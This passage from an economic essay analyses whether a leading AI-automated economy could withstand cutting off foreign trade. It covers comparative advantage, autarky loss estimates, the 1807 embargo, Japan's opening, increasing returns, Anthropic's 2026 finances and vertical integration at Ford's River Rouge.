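For a long time, new machines increased the demand for horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, English railways replaced most long-distance coach services but created so much local traffic to and from stations that the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horse numbers fell only when engines could do nearly everything a horse did. By 1960 the American horse population was 85% below its peak.

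The essay explains the decline with a simple example. A horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with three acres to plow could have the horse plow one and use the tractor time saved to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer will get rid of the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Horses also needed stables and human attention, which tractors did not make cheaper.

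Economist Brian Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* (2026) that the comparison between workers and horses assumes too much. Demand for human labor would disappear only if no product that anyone buys involved a person at any stage of its supply chain. When machines make one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and so far much of that money has gone to services that employ many people, an alternative source of work that horses lacked.

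Unlike a horse that earned less than its keep and had no field of its own to graze, a country whose labor has lost its value abroad also still has its land and can go on producing for itself. Restrepo uses a similar argument to show that AI cannot lower total wages if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could always set up a zone without AI, where they would produce and earn what they did before. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

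Restrepo adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, since people own those inputs too. This protects a country as a whole better than a worker who owns none of them, because higher land prices could ruin tenants even as they made the country richer.

### Whether the leader would leave others alone

Ricardo's theorem compares trade with no trade. It assumes that a country that refuses an offer keeps what it has, and it does not cover whether the stronger side could gain more by taking the weaker side's property. In a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Yudkowsky notes that the theorem did not imply that Europeans would gain more by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land, because Native American labor was not necessarily worth more to them than the land. Europeans did both, buying furs and deerskins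 over a long period while they took most of the continent.

The robot example shows how the leader's incentive can shift from buying goods to seizing land. Suppose the leader runs short of farmland, and its machines could grow 2,000 grain on land where foreigners grow 400. Buying the harvest gives the leader at most 400 grain, minus what it pays for it. Taking the land gives it 2,000, minus the cost of a war and of holding the territory. But it could also rent the land for 1,000 grain a year. The owners would then get more than twice their old harvest, and the leader would keep 1,000 without a war.

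Renting is better for both sides than leaving the land as it is, and it is better for the leader than a war that costs more than the rent. Whether the leader will choose to rent depends on how well the owners can defend themselves, and on whether the leader respects borders or fears other countries' reactions. Comparative advantage does not determine that choice. A leader that outgrows the world peacefully, as Davidson imagines, has by definition chosen not to use force, but its partners' security then depends on that decision.

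### What the rest of the world could still sell

A country whose labor earns little can still export other things, possibly including goods that people value because a human made them. Albrecht describes experiments by the economist Alex Imas in which people valued an artwork more when others could not buy it, by 44% if a human made it and 21% if AI did. Albrecht also calculates that if only 15% of spending went to goods and services with at least 30% human labor, labor would still receive 4.5% of all spending.

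He takes seriously the economist Philip Trammell's contrary argument that AI will keep inventing products that compete for the same money. Original Coca-Cola's share of the soda market similarly fell from half to below a fifth as new drinks appeared. Going to a concert also takes time that people could spend on entertainment from AI.

If people continue to prefer some work done by humans, most of the supply will be abroad, because any single leading country has only a minority of the world's people. The leader's citizens might spend heavily on foreign music, handmade furniture and holidays, but its factories don't need any of these. Losing them would make life duller without slowing growth, so the leader would have a reason to trade but would not depend on it.

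A growing machine economy needs minerals, as well as land for solar panels, data centers and mines, and building more machines cannot create more of either. If everything else becomes cheap to make, a rising share of income may go to whoever owns the land and minerals. A large country with deserts and copper might therefore earn more by supplying these to the leading economy than it ever earned from its workers' labor. A crowded country that imports raw materials and exports skilled work, as Japan and the Netherlands largely do, would be in a much weaker position.

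Those countries would still have their existing factories, which are valuable because replacing them takes time. Suppose the leader knows how to build a plant that makes a vital chip material, but would need two years to do it. Until then, the owner of an existing foreign plant can charge up to the value of what the leader would lose without the material, which could be a large part of its chip production. Once the leader's own plant opens, the foreign owner can charge no more than it costs the leader to make the material.

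## What cutting off trade costs, and for how long

While the leader waited two years for its own plant, it would lose output. Economists who estimate such losses for whole countries define the gains from trade as the share of income a country would lose by moving to autarky. This definition compares a trading country with one that has already adapted to life without trade, so it leaves out the months of adjustment, when the losses may be much larger.

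### A formula for the loss

In a large class of standard trade models, two numbers are enough to calculate this loss, as Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012) proved in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods, and ε measures how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. If the cost of importing rises by 1%, spending on imports falls by about ε% relative to spending on domestic goods.

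The formula follows from the simplest of these models, in which each country makes one distinctive good and buyers want some of every country's good. Let W be a country's wage divided by the average price of what its people buy. When foreign goods are cheap, W is high and people spend a smaller share of their income, λ, on home goods. In this model λ = W^(−ε), so W = λ^(−1/ε). In autarky people buy only home goods, so λ and W both equal 1. Cutting off trade therefore lowers real income from λ^(−1/ε) to 1, and dividing that fall by the starting income gives the formula.

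In 2000, imports made up 7% of American spending, so λ was 0.93. The loss then depends on ε:

| ε | Income lost in autarky |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.066 | 67% |

Studies of trade flows estimate ε at between 5 and 10, which is why Arkolakis and colleagues calculate a loss of only 0.7% to 1.4%. The lower values illustrate what might happen when buyers have little time to find or build substitutes. A country might lose a quarter of its income soon after trade stopped and about 1% in the long run. Automated engineers would help mainly by shortening the time it takes for the larger loss to shrink to the smaller one.

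The formula is less reliable for a complete end to trade than for a small reduction. Economists estimate ε from ordinary changes in trade, when buyers give up the imports that are easiest to replace. The calculation for autarky assumes that the last import is as easy to replace as the first.

### Why a cheap import can be costly to lose

Suppose the foreign lubricant mentioned earlier makes up 2% of an economy's costs. If its supply shrinks and everything else stays the same, the damage depends on how well other inputs can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the lubricant's price doubles relative to that of other inputs, producers cut their use of it relative to those inputs by half if the elasticity is 1, but by only 13% if it is 0.2.

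| Lubricant still available | Output lost, elasticity 1 | Output lost, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.4% | 6% |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 36% |
| A tenth | 4.5% | 73% |

The lubricant's small share of costs is misleading because it rises as the lubricant becomes scarce. With an elasticity of 0.2 and a quarter of the usual supply, it goes from 2% to 84% as producers bid up the price to keep their other machines running.

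Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *Networks, Barriers, and Trade*, work through a similar case in which a country imports only energy. The damage is worst when every industry needs energy, since consumers then cannot switch to goods made without it. They also estimated the losses from autarky for real countries, using 2008 data on 30 industries in each:

| Country | Ignoring trade in parts and materials | Including it | Including it, with inputs that are hard to substitute |
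|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| Japan | 2.4% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| France | 9.8% | 18.5% | 30.2% |
| Mexico | 11.5% | 16.2% | 44.5% |

The 13% loss for the United States is about nine times the highest figure from the simple formula but is probably still too low for the first months of autarky. The model treats home and foreign goods within each industry as fairly close substitutes. ASML's machines fall within a broad category of equipment, so the model treats them as if other machinery could do their job. Japan's result is especially hard to believe as a short-run estimate because the country imports nearly all its oil.

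The loss also depends on how quickly workers can change jobs. The published version of *Networks, Barriers, and Trade* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2024) considers an economy that produces commodities and services, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 between them. When commodity imports become more expensive, the part of the loss that comes from poor substitution is ten times as large if workers cannot move from services into commodity production as it is if they can. Machines that can load any skill would remove much of this problem, although a furnace still could not do the work of a chip plant.

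Full automation might also remove the part of the loss that comes from unemployment. A trade shock causes unemployment if wages don't fall and the central bank keeps prices stable. In Baqaee and Farhi's example, the total loss is then the direct loss divided by one minus labor's share of income. When labor receives half of all income, the total is twice the direct loss. The extra loss disappears as labor's share approaches zero, which Restrepo expects to happen after full automation.

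### The American embargo

Countries have occasionally come close to ending all foreign trade. In December 1807, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, the United States Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. The British navy had been seizing American ships and forcing sailors into its service, and Jefferson hoped losing American trade would make Britain stop.

The embargo lasted 14 months, and *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) estimates its cost from the price changes. Prices of the main exports, such as cotton and flour, fell by about 27% at home because farmers could not sell them abroad. Prices of imports rose by about a third. At these new prices, the goods that Americans had imported in 1807 would have cost $113 million, while their exports and shipping services would have earned $66 million. The difference of $47 million is a first estimate of the loss.

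Irwin then made several deductions. Some ships still arrived and paid customs duties, and the trade figures needed a small correction for the imbalance between imports and exports. Producers and consumers also switched to other goods, which saved perhaps $5 million. The remaining loss was $33 million, or about 5% of national income, with a plausible range of 4.2% to 5.5%. An earlier draft, Irwin (2001), had put it at 8%. Exports and shipping had earned about 13% of national income before the embargo, so the country lost much less than the value of its trade.

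This is useful evidence about a sudden break, because American producers had little time to replace imports. But nearly half of those imports were goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which East Coast producers could not easily supply but few workshops needed to keep running. A modern economy that lost its chip-making chemicals would face a different problem, because its chip factories need them to operate.

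The country would not tolerate even a 5% loss. The House of Representatives approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809, with British policy unchanged, only 33 members voted to keep it and 82 voted against. In New England, support fell from 19 votes to one.

### Japan before and after 1859

Japan's rulers closed the country in 1639 and for two centuries allowed only a little trade with Dutch and Chinese merchants. They agreed to open it after American warships arrived in 1853, and trade began in July 1859. Within a few years Japan had almost free trade, which lets economists compare the same economy with and without foreign goods.

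Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53 to afford what trade could have given it. They valued the goods Japan imported and exported from 1868 to 1875 at the prices Japanese buyers had paid before the country opened to trade, after reducing the quantities slightly to allow for economic growth.

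At those prices, the imports were worth about 0.22 gold ryo (the Japanese currency) more per person than the exports. Income per person was somewhere between 2.4 and 4 ryo, so the gain was at most 8% or 9% of income. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that Japan could produce more silk and tea for export without raising unit costs. Much of the gain came from woolens and muskets, which had been very expensive during Japan's isolation. Japan made no woolens, and its weapons technology had stagnated.

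The estimate deliberately leaves out the benefits of foreign technology. When Japan opened, its people still spun cotton by hand, and its ironmakers used methods like those of fifteenth-century Europe. J. Richard Huber had earlier estimated that trade raised real income by as much as 65%. But he used city workers' wages and included years when Japan was already importing Western techniques, so his figure combines the benefits of buying foreign goods with those of learning foreign methods.

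Learning may well have mattered more. Income per person had probably grown by 0.4% a year or less before Japan opened to trade, and it grew by about 1.5% a year in the late nineteenth century. After 30 years, income is 39% higher at the faster rate than at the slower one. Japan also invested heavily, so trade was not the only cause, but Bernhofen and Brown expect such long-run effects to be much larger than the 8% or 9% they measured. A leader in AI would have less learning to lose than Japan did, because Japan was catching up with countries that already had better methods.

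### Falling behind and growing back

Davidson accepts that a break with the rest of the world could cost a modern country far more than these cases suggest. Growth requires many distinct products, such as roads, robots, solar panels and chip-making machines, and no country makes all the essential ones. He replies in the Forethought essay that a fast-growing leader could withstand the loss. If it starts with more than half of world output and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, the leader still has more than half and can then outgrow the others.

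A fall to a third is about five times the loss that Baqaee and Farhi estimate for the United States, so Davidson assumes a large loss from autarky. He also assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose instead that the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40, and that each sells 10 units to the other. If ε is 1 on both sides, the formula gives a loss of 17% for the leader and 25% for the rest, because the same trade is a smaller part of a larger economy. The leader's share of world output then rises to 62.5%. But if the leader's imports are harder to replace, with an ε of 0.25 while the rest of the world's stays at 1, the leader loses 52% and ends with slightly less than half of world output.

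Recovering from a threefold fall takes about 1.6 doublings, as calculated earlier, if the economy keeps its old growth rate. It takes longer if growth slows along with output:

| Doubling time before the fall | Recovery at the old growth rate | Recovery if growth slows in proportion to output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 48 years | 87 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 month | 7 weeks | 12.5 weeks |

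The slower recovery follows from Forethought's own equation for superexponential growth, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting level and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy that loses two thirds of its output also grows at a third of its previous rate. It then takes as long to recover as it first took to grow from that lower level. This weakens Davidson's reply only a little, since a delay of three months is still short.

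### When growth needs the missing import

A more serious problem for Davidson's reply is that a missing input could stop growth altogether. If the leader can replace that input quickly, its idle factories restart and output recovers faster than the table suggests. Otherwise, its earlier doubling time is a poor guide to how long recovery would take.

Suppose every new robot needs a foreign bearing that the leader would take five years to learn to make, and a tenth of its robots wear out each year. After five years it has 59% of its robots left. Once it can make the bearing, an economy that doubles every month needs only 23 days to replace the lost robots, and one that doubles every year needs nine months. Because both must first wait five years, making growth twelve times faster shortens the total recovery time in this example by only about an eighth.

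An economy able to double every month would have excellent engineers and could build a test plant in days. That is good reason to expect it to replace missing inputs much faster than today's economies could, and perhaps to make a bearing in less than five years. But a fast doubling time mainly shows that an economy can copy machines it already knows how to make, using parts it can already get. Making a missing part for the first time also takes physical trial and error. If replacing an input takes eight years of design and two years of physical testing, engineers who work a hundred times faster reduce the total from ten years to just over two.

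Stockpiles help less when growth is fast. A stock that would last a year at the current rate of use runs out in about nine months if use doubles every year, and in a little over three months if it doubles every month. The leader could make the stock last longer by growing more slowly, but it would then give up some of the speed that was supposed to make cutting off trade bearable.

A delay also lowers the leader's relative position more when the world economy is growing fast. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the others 40, and both double their output every year. If a missing part holds the leader's output at 60 for two years while the others keep growing, the others' output reaches 160, and the leader's share falls from 60% to 27%.

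### Separating gradually

Davidson considers gradual separation especially plausible. The leader would reduce its trade over time, so that its output kept growing, but more slowly than with trade. Suppose output would double every year with trade, and the leader spreads the threefold loss over three years. Output then grows by 39% a year instead of 100%. After three years it is 2.7 times its starting level, the same as if the leader had cut off trade at once and kept doubling from the lower level. But the leader's total output over the three years is about 50% higher, because it avoids the initial collapse.

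How quickly a leading economy can cut off trade without a fall in output depends on how fast it grows. Losing trade would cut its output by a factor of three, so the economy must double at least 1.6 times during the withdrawal to offset the loss. At the pace of recent history, that takes 48 years. A leader that began before growth accelerated would therefore have to withdraw very slowly or accept some decline in output.

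If the leader separates gradually, it can also keep buying the missing bearing until its own bearing plant works, so growth need not stop. But it has to build plants that duplicate foreign ones and may produce at a higher cost. Foreign suppliers might notice the plan and stop selling before those plants are ready. The leader has to identify every import it depends on, including parts that its suppliers' suppliers buy abroad, because a single overlooked part could still halt production.

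## Market size and increasing returns

If a leading AI economy withdrew from trade, the duplicate plants it built would probably have higher costs, partly because they would have fewer customers. Adam Smith explained the problem in 1776, in a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* titled *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*. A full-time nailer could make 300,000 nails a year, but in the remote Scottish Highlands he could not have sold even 1,000. A country smith there had to do every kind of ironwork, so he got less practice at making nails. In his lectures, Smith estimated that a smith who seldom made nails could make three or four hundred a day, while a boy used to the work could make two thousand.

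Machines that can load any skill would not need to specialize to become skilled, as a country smith would, but the owner of a machine that makes only nails would still have to sell a great many of them to recover its cost.

### Why larger markets have lower costs

An industry has increasing returns if its cost per unit falls as it produces more. This can happen because of fixed costs, learning or ideas.

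A fixed cost is one that a firm pays once, however much it sells. Suppose a design costs 100 and each unit then costs 1 to make. With 100 buyers, the average cost is 2. If trade ends and only the quarter of buyers at home remain, the average cost rises to 5. It returns to 2 once the home economy has grown fourfold and has as many buyers as the whole market had before. Replacing the lost foreign buyers therefore requires two doublings of the home economy, which take 60 years at past growth rates and two years if the economy doubles every year.

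| Doublings since trade ended | Average cost, home buyers only | Average cost if trade had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

The leader still pays more than it would with trade, but the difference shrinks from 150% to about 5% after six doublings because a larger economy spreads its fixed costs over more output.

The example overstates the immediate damage because the leader has already paid for its existing designs and can keep making those products at 1 each. Automated engineers would also make new designs cheaper. If a design cost 25 instead of 100, the 25 home buyers would pay an average of 2 straight away.

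It is harder to reduce the cost of factories than the cost of designs. Noah Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If that continues, a home market that doubles every year needs two years and eight months to bring the average cost back to 2, instead of the two years it would need if the factory's cost stayed fixed. A market that doubles every 30 years never brings it back to 2, because the factory's cost grows faster than its sales.

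A firm's costs fall as it gains experience. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% each time the total number of units it has made doubles. When trade ends, the leader keeps the experience it has, so its costs continue to fall, but more slowly. In an economy that doubles every year, total production to date also doubles about every year. If sales drop to a quarter of their previous level and then resume their growth, the next doubling of total production takes 2.3 years.

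The leader is at a much greater disadvantage in goods it used to import. If a foreign supplier has made a million units and the leader's new plant has made a thousand, the plant is ten doublings of cumulative output behind and its costs are about nine times as high. Automated plants could share every lesson immediately, and engineers could learn some things from simulations, so the leader might catch up in far fewer units than the supplier needed, though it would still have to make some poor-quality units first.

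Ideas cost the same to develop however many people use them. A country that wants a second factory has to build one, but it can use an existing chemical formula everywhere at once. More users therefore make more ideas worth developing. If an idea costs 100 to develop and is worth 1.5 to each user, it is worth developing for a world market of 100 users but not for a home market of 25. This is one reason why, as Hanson argued, a richer world can keep spending more on chip design. If automated researchers could develop the same idea for 30, it would be worth developing for the home market alone.

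### Krugman's model of trade

Around 1980 the economist Paul Krugman used increasing returns to explain why similar countries trade so much with one another. In outline, his model works like this:

1. Each firm makes its own version of a product and pays a fixed cost to do so.
2. Buyers like variety, but the fixed cost limits how many versions a country can support.
3. A country with twice as many workers can support twice as many versions.
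4. When two countries trade, buyers in each can choose from the versions made in both.

Two countries with identical workers and technology therefore gain from trade, unlike in Ricardo's model. Even if the leader gave its machines to everyone, countries would still trade different versions of cars, drugs or machine tools.

In the simplest version of the model, real income per worker is proportional to N^(1/(σ−1)), where N is the number of workers in the trading area and σ is the elasticity of substitution between versions. In an automated economy, N would be the number of machine workers. If σ is 5 and trade costs nothing, a country with a share s of the world's workers loses a fraction 1 − s^(1/4) of its income in autarky. This is the formula of Arkolakis and colleagues with λ = s and ε = 4.

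| Leader's share of the world | Leader's loss | Loss of the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 3% |
| 25% | 29% | 7% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 3% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 68% |

If trade ended, a leader with a quarter of the world economy would lose four times as large a share of its income as everyone else, and its share of world output would fall to about 20%. Davidson's assumption that both sides lose equally holds in this model only if the leader starts with half of the world economy. If the leader starts with more than half, ending trade raises its share of world output.

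### Small countries are richer than the models predict

If income per worker rose with the fourth root of size, a country one hundredth as large as the United States would be only 32% as rich. Many small countries are far richer than that. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, point out that the richest country in 2000 was Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, and that of the five most populous countries only the United States was rich.

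They explain this by treating openness as a substitute for size. In their model, a country's effective market is S + (1 − S)ω, where S is its share of the world and ω measures openness, from 0 for a closed country to 1 for a fully open one. A country with a quarter of the world has an effective market of 0.25 if closed and 1 if fully open. A country with 1% of the world gains far more by opening up, because its effective market grows from 0.01 to 1.

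Data from up to 113 countries between 1960 and 1999 fit this pattern. In countries with fewer than 6.7 million people, the correlation between openness and growth was 0.51, while in larger ones it was only 0.10. Alesina and colleagues then estimated how much each country's annual growth per person would change, after allowing for initial income and other influences:

| Change | Country | Extra growth per year |
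|---|---|---|
| Trade rises by 42% of GDP | Seychelles (the smallest in the sample) | 1.40 percentage points |
| Trade rises by 42% of GDP | Mali (the median, 6.6 million people) | 0.42 percentage points |
| Population is ten times as large | Argentina (trade 15% of GDP) | 0.78 percentage points |
| Population is ten times as large | South Korea (trade 54% of GDP) | 0.33 percentage points |

The estimated benefit of openness falls to zero for a country as populous as France. Taken literally, the same equation implies that openness harms larger countries, so the exact cutoff deserves little trust. The economists Francisco Rodríguez and Dani Rodrik had also criticized earlier studies of this kind, because countries that restrict trade tend to have other policies that slow growth. The finding that openness helps small countries more than large ones is more reliable, since it held under several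 changes in how Alesina and colleagues measured size and openness.

Trade may still not be the main reason why small countries are rich. Ramondo, Rodríguez-Clare and Saborío-Rodríguez (2016), in *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects*, argue that the usual models exaggerate the benefits of size because they assume that goods move freely within each country. In reality a factory in Ohio has to pay to reach customers in California, so the United States gets less out of its size than the models suggest. Ramondo and colleagues instead treated each country as a collection of regions with trade costs between them. The *Online Appendix to Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects* lists the real wages that each version of the model predicts, with the American level set at 1:

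| | Size only | Size and foreign trade | Size and internal trade costs | All three | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average of the six smallest countries | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Adding foreign trade to the simplest model brings Denmark's predicted wage only slightly closer to its actual wage, while adding internal trade costs closes more than half of the gap. Even the full model makes small countries poorer than they really are. One possible reason is that they use foreign ideas without importing the goods that contain them. But when Ramondo and colleagues added production by multinational firms, which carry techniques abroad, the predictions improved little.

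The full model also estimates the gain from trade compared with autarky at 46% for Iceland, 22% for Denmark and only 2.2% for the United States. This last is far below the 29% in the Krugman table because real trade is costly and Americans buy most goods domestically. Like the results of the simple trade formula, the American figure leaves out bottleneck inputs. For an economy as large as the American one, losing particular suppliers is probably a greater danger than having a smaller market.

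Internal trade costs also affect how well the leader's home market could replace the world market. Adam Smith noticed that ancient Egypt, India and China had grown rich without encouraging foreign commerce, and he credited the rivers and canals that carried goods cheaply within their borders. By his figures, six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty wagons and four hundred horses. A leader with automated trucks, trains and ports could likewise enlarge its effective market without gaining customers abroad.

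When borders are closed to trade, countries can also enlarge their markets by taking territory, which is more dangerous. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* recounts how the British prime minister told the French ambassador in 1897 that Britain would be less keen to annex territory if France were less protectionist. *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, by the same three economists, argues that large countries have an economic advantage when trade is restricted, because a country's borders then determine the size of its market. If other countries refused to buy from the leading AI economy, it would have more reason to want to control them.

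### Whether an automated economy could be its own market

The orders that make up a market do not have to come from consumers. Suppose an economy has machines worth 100 that produce goods worth 200 a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. To double its stock of machines in a year, it must build new ones worth 110, or more than half its output. Much of the rest might go to energy, repairs and data centers. Investment is only about a fifth of output in the United States today.

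Orders for machines may spread fixed costs especially well, because a robot factory can order a million identical motors, while people want shoes in hundreds of styles. In the earlier example, 25 domestic buyers ordering four units each bring the average cost down to 2, just as 100 buyers ordering one unit each would. The leader's film studios and fashion houses would not benefit in the same way, and they could not easily switch to making motors when their foreign sales ended.

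Private investors might still stop ordering robots if they saw no buyers for the final goods. A government that wanted a larger share of world output, or more military power, could keep ordering them anyway. The leading economy could therefore replace foreign demand, but some of the new demand might have to come from the state, and citizens would have less to consume for a given level of output.

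One very large organization might also make better use of a small market than many separate firms could. If a design cost 100 and each unit costs 1 to make, the design's owner has to charge more than 1 per unit to recover the 100, so a buyer who values the product at 1.5 may go without. Dai notes that when monopolies in different industries merge, they can supply one another at the cost of making one more unit. Because copies of one AI could run a much larger company than people can, Dai thinks some countries might put all their industries under a single AI to outcompete other countries. Such a country would use each design wherever a unit was worth more than 1, but it would lose the competition that exposes bad designs.

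The leader would have to replace foreign researchers as well as foreign customers. If it had a quarter of the world's researchers when trade ended, it would need four times as many to match the former world total, or two doublings of the computing power that runs its AI researchers.

More researchers do not guarantee proportionally more progress. The economist Charles Jones observed that the number of researchers had risen enormously while growth in industrial countries stayed roughly constant from the 1870s on. If extra researchers add less and less, the leader gains less from running millions of AI researchers, but it also loses less when it can no longer use the work of researchers abroad. Other economists have found that countries with more scientists did not grow noticeably faster. Such comparisons cannot show how large the leader's loss would be, because small countries import technology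 and none of them had to rely on its own ideas alone.

### What foreign customers pay for now

In 2026 the leading AI companies still depended on customers and investors to pay for their computers. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion and its spending on computing and infrastructure was $18.8 billion.

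About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news report on its IPO filing, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that share stayed the same, foreign customers paid about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026, equal to 59% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure. Without that revenue, and with costs unchanged, its operating loss for the period would have risen from $1.3 billion to more than $12 billion.

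Without foreign customers, Anthropic would have saved some money, because the chips that serve them could have done other work. It spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing power in the third quarter and might have needed less with fewer customers. Foreign users also bring in less money than one would expect from their number. Anthropic reported in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, but subscriptions provided less than a fifth of its revenue that year.

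In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in one funding round, about six times its estimated foreign revenue for the first nine months of the year. But investors were presumably paying for a share of future sales around the world, so losing foreign markets would both cut revenue and make money harder to raise. Sacra reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and $69.8 billion in spending commitments due over the following year.

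Fast growth would also help a company replace the revenue it lost by giving up foreign customers. A company that loses a third of its revenue has to increase the rest by half to recover. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, so at that pace American sales alone would have made up the loss in a little over three months. Growth that fast may not last, and a chip maker would find recovery harder because it cannot shrink a factory built to supply the world. Until machines can build and run the next data center without paid outside suppliers, a leading company that gave up its foreign customers would have to raise the money at home, from other customers, investors or the government.

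## Vertical integration in firms, its reversal, and what AI changes

An AI company could pay less to outside suppliers by doing more of their work itself. Economists call this vertical integration, in which one organization carries out successive stages of production instead of buying from others. A company that drops its suppliers faces a smaller version of the problem a country faces when it stops trading, so the record of companies that tried it is useful evidence. Their problem was easier than that of a country in autarky, because they could go back to buying from suppliers.

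### Why firms make some things and buy others

If prices can coordinate production, it is not obvious why companies exist. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that a worker usually moves to another department because a manager orders it, not because pay has risen there. He explained this by the cost of using a market. Buyers must find prices, negotiate, and write a contract for each deal, and they often can't say years ahead exactly what they will want a supplier to do. An employment contract avoids much of this because the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

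Managing has costs too, which is why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm takes on more activities, each additional one costs more to organize, and managers more often put people and equipment to the wrong use. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying on the market or having another firm do the work.

Coase also noticed that if firm A wants to stop buying from firm B, it has to take over everything that B does. Otherwise it will still have to buy something, just a different product. This difficulty affects every attempt at self-sufficiency. For example, a carmaker that builds its own steel mill has to buy ore, and if it then buys an iron mine, it needs mining machines.

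Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, used Adam Smith's principle to explain which activities a firm gives up. Some processes have increasing returns, but a small industry may not need enough of such a process to keep a specialist in business, so each firm has to do it for itself. Once the industry has grown, a specialist can serve all the firms at a lower cost.

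Stigler concluded that young industries make their own materials and equipment, growing industries hand these tasks to specialists, and declining industries take them back. American cotton mills, for example, at first had their own machine shops. These shops became a separate industry, which gradually stopped making other products such as locomotives and machine tools. When demand for cotton machinery fell in the 1920s, the machinery firms began making oil burners and refrigerators.

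His most striking example is the gun trade of Birmingham, England, which employed about 5,800 people in 1861. A master gunmaker rarely had a factory. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent makers, then sent them to a long series of craftsmen who each did one step of the assembly. Dozens of small firms could make a complicated product this way with hardly any central management. But Stigler added that the later success of American methods suggested Birmingham's system was poor at technical experimentation.

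Stigler's statistics were weaker evidence than his examples. Among American manufacturers with several plants, the share in which one plant supplied another fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937, but the integrated firms may have grown larger. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) later confirmed his prediction in a mathematical model of markets where firms compete and new ones can enter freely.

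Stigler also warned small countries against copying American industry. They could adopt its current methods, but without specialists to improve materials and products, they would lack the means to find new methods. A leading AI economy that stopped trading might at first have the same problem, even with plenty of automated engineers.

### River Rouge and Fordlandia

The first American carmakers did not follow Stigler's sequence for long. According to *Explaining Vertical Integration* (Langlois and Robertson, 1989), they soon stopped improvising their own parts and assembled cars from bicycle wheels, wooden carriage bodies and other products that existing firms made. Ford Motor Company began to make more for itself only when it developed mass production.

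One reason was that Ford's engineers understood what they needed better than any supplier did. Toolmakers could have built the special machines for the Model T, but Ford would have had to explain a production process that its own staff were still working out. Demand was growing so fast that even a short delay was expensive, so Ford designed many of the tools itself.

Integration in one area also led to more in others. The Keim mill in Buffalo began supplying Ford with pressed-steel parts in 1908, and Ford bought it in 1911. When the mill's workers went on strike the next year, Ford moved the machinery to its own plant in Michigan. Engineers there saw the presses at work and adapted them to make crankcases, axles and even car bodies.

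Henry Ford's most ambitious project was the River Rouge complex near Detroit, which the company built between 1917 and 1928. Ford wanted a continuous process from raw material to finished car, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025), a history by the museum that runs the plant's tours. The company owned 700,000 acres of forests, iron mines and limestone quarries, as well as coal mines, a railroad and a fleet of ore ships. The Rouge had its own blast furnaces, glass plant and power station. The site had 93 buildings and 120 miles of conveyors, according to The Henry Ford's *History of the Rouge*. Employment reached 103,000 in 1929. In a 1940 diagram, the company advertised that it took 28 hours to build a complete car (The Henry Ford, *The Rouge*).

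Even so, Ford never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers. The Rouge probably came closer to self-sufficiency than any other factory of its size, but it still relied on thousands of other firms in an open economy.

Ford could not get rubber in Michigan. In 1922 a British scheme tried to raise the price of rubber far above the cost of production, and American buyers looked for other sources. Stigler describes a similar response in Germany, where steel companies bought coal mines to escape a coal cartel's prices. In 1927 Ford obtained 2.5 million acres in the Brazilian Amazon, enough, by an early estimate, to supply tires for two million cars a year. The Henry Ford's *Ford Rubber Plantations in Brazil* (2025) describes what followed.

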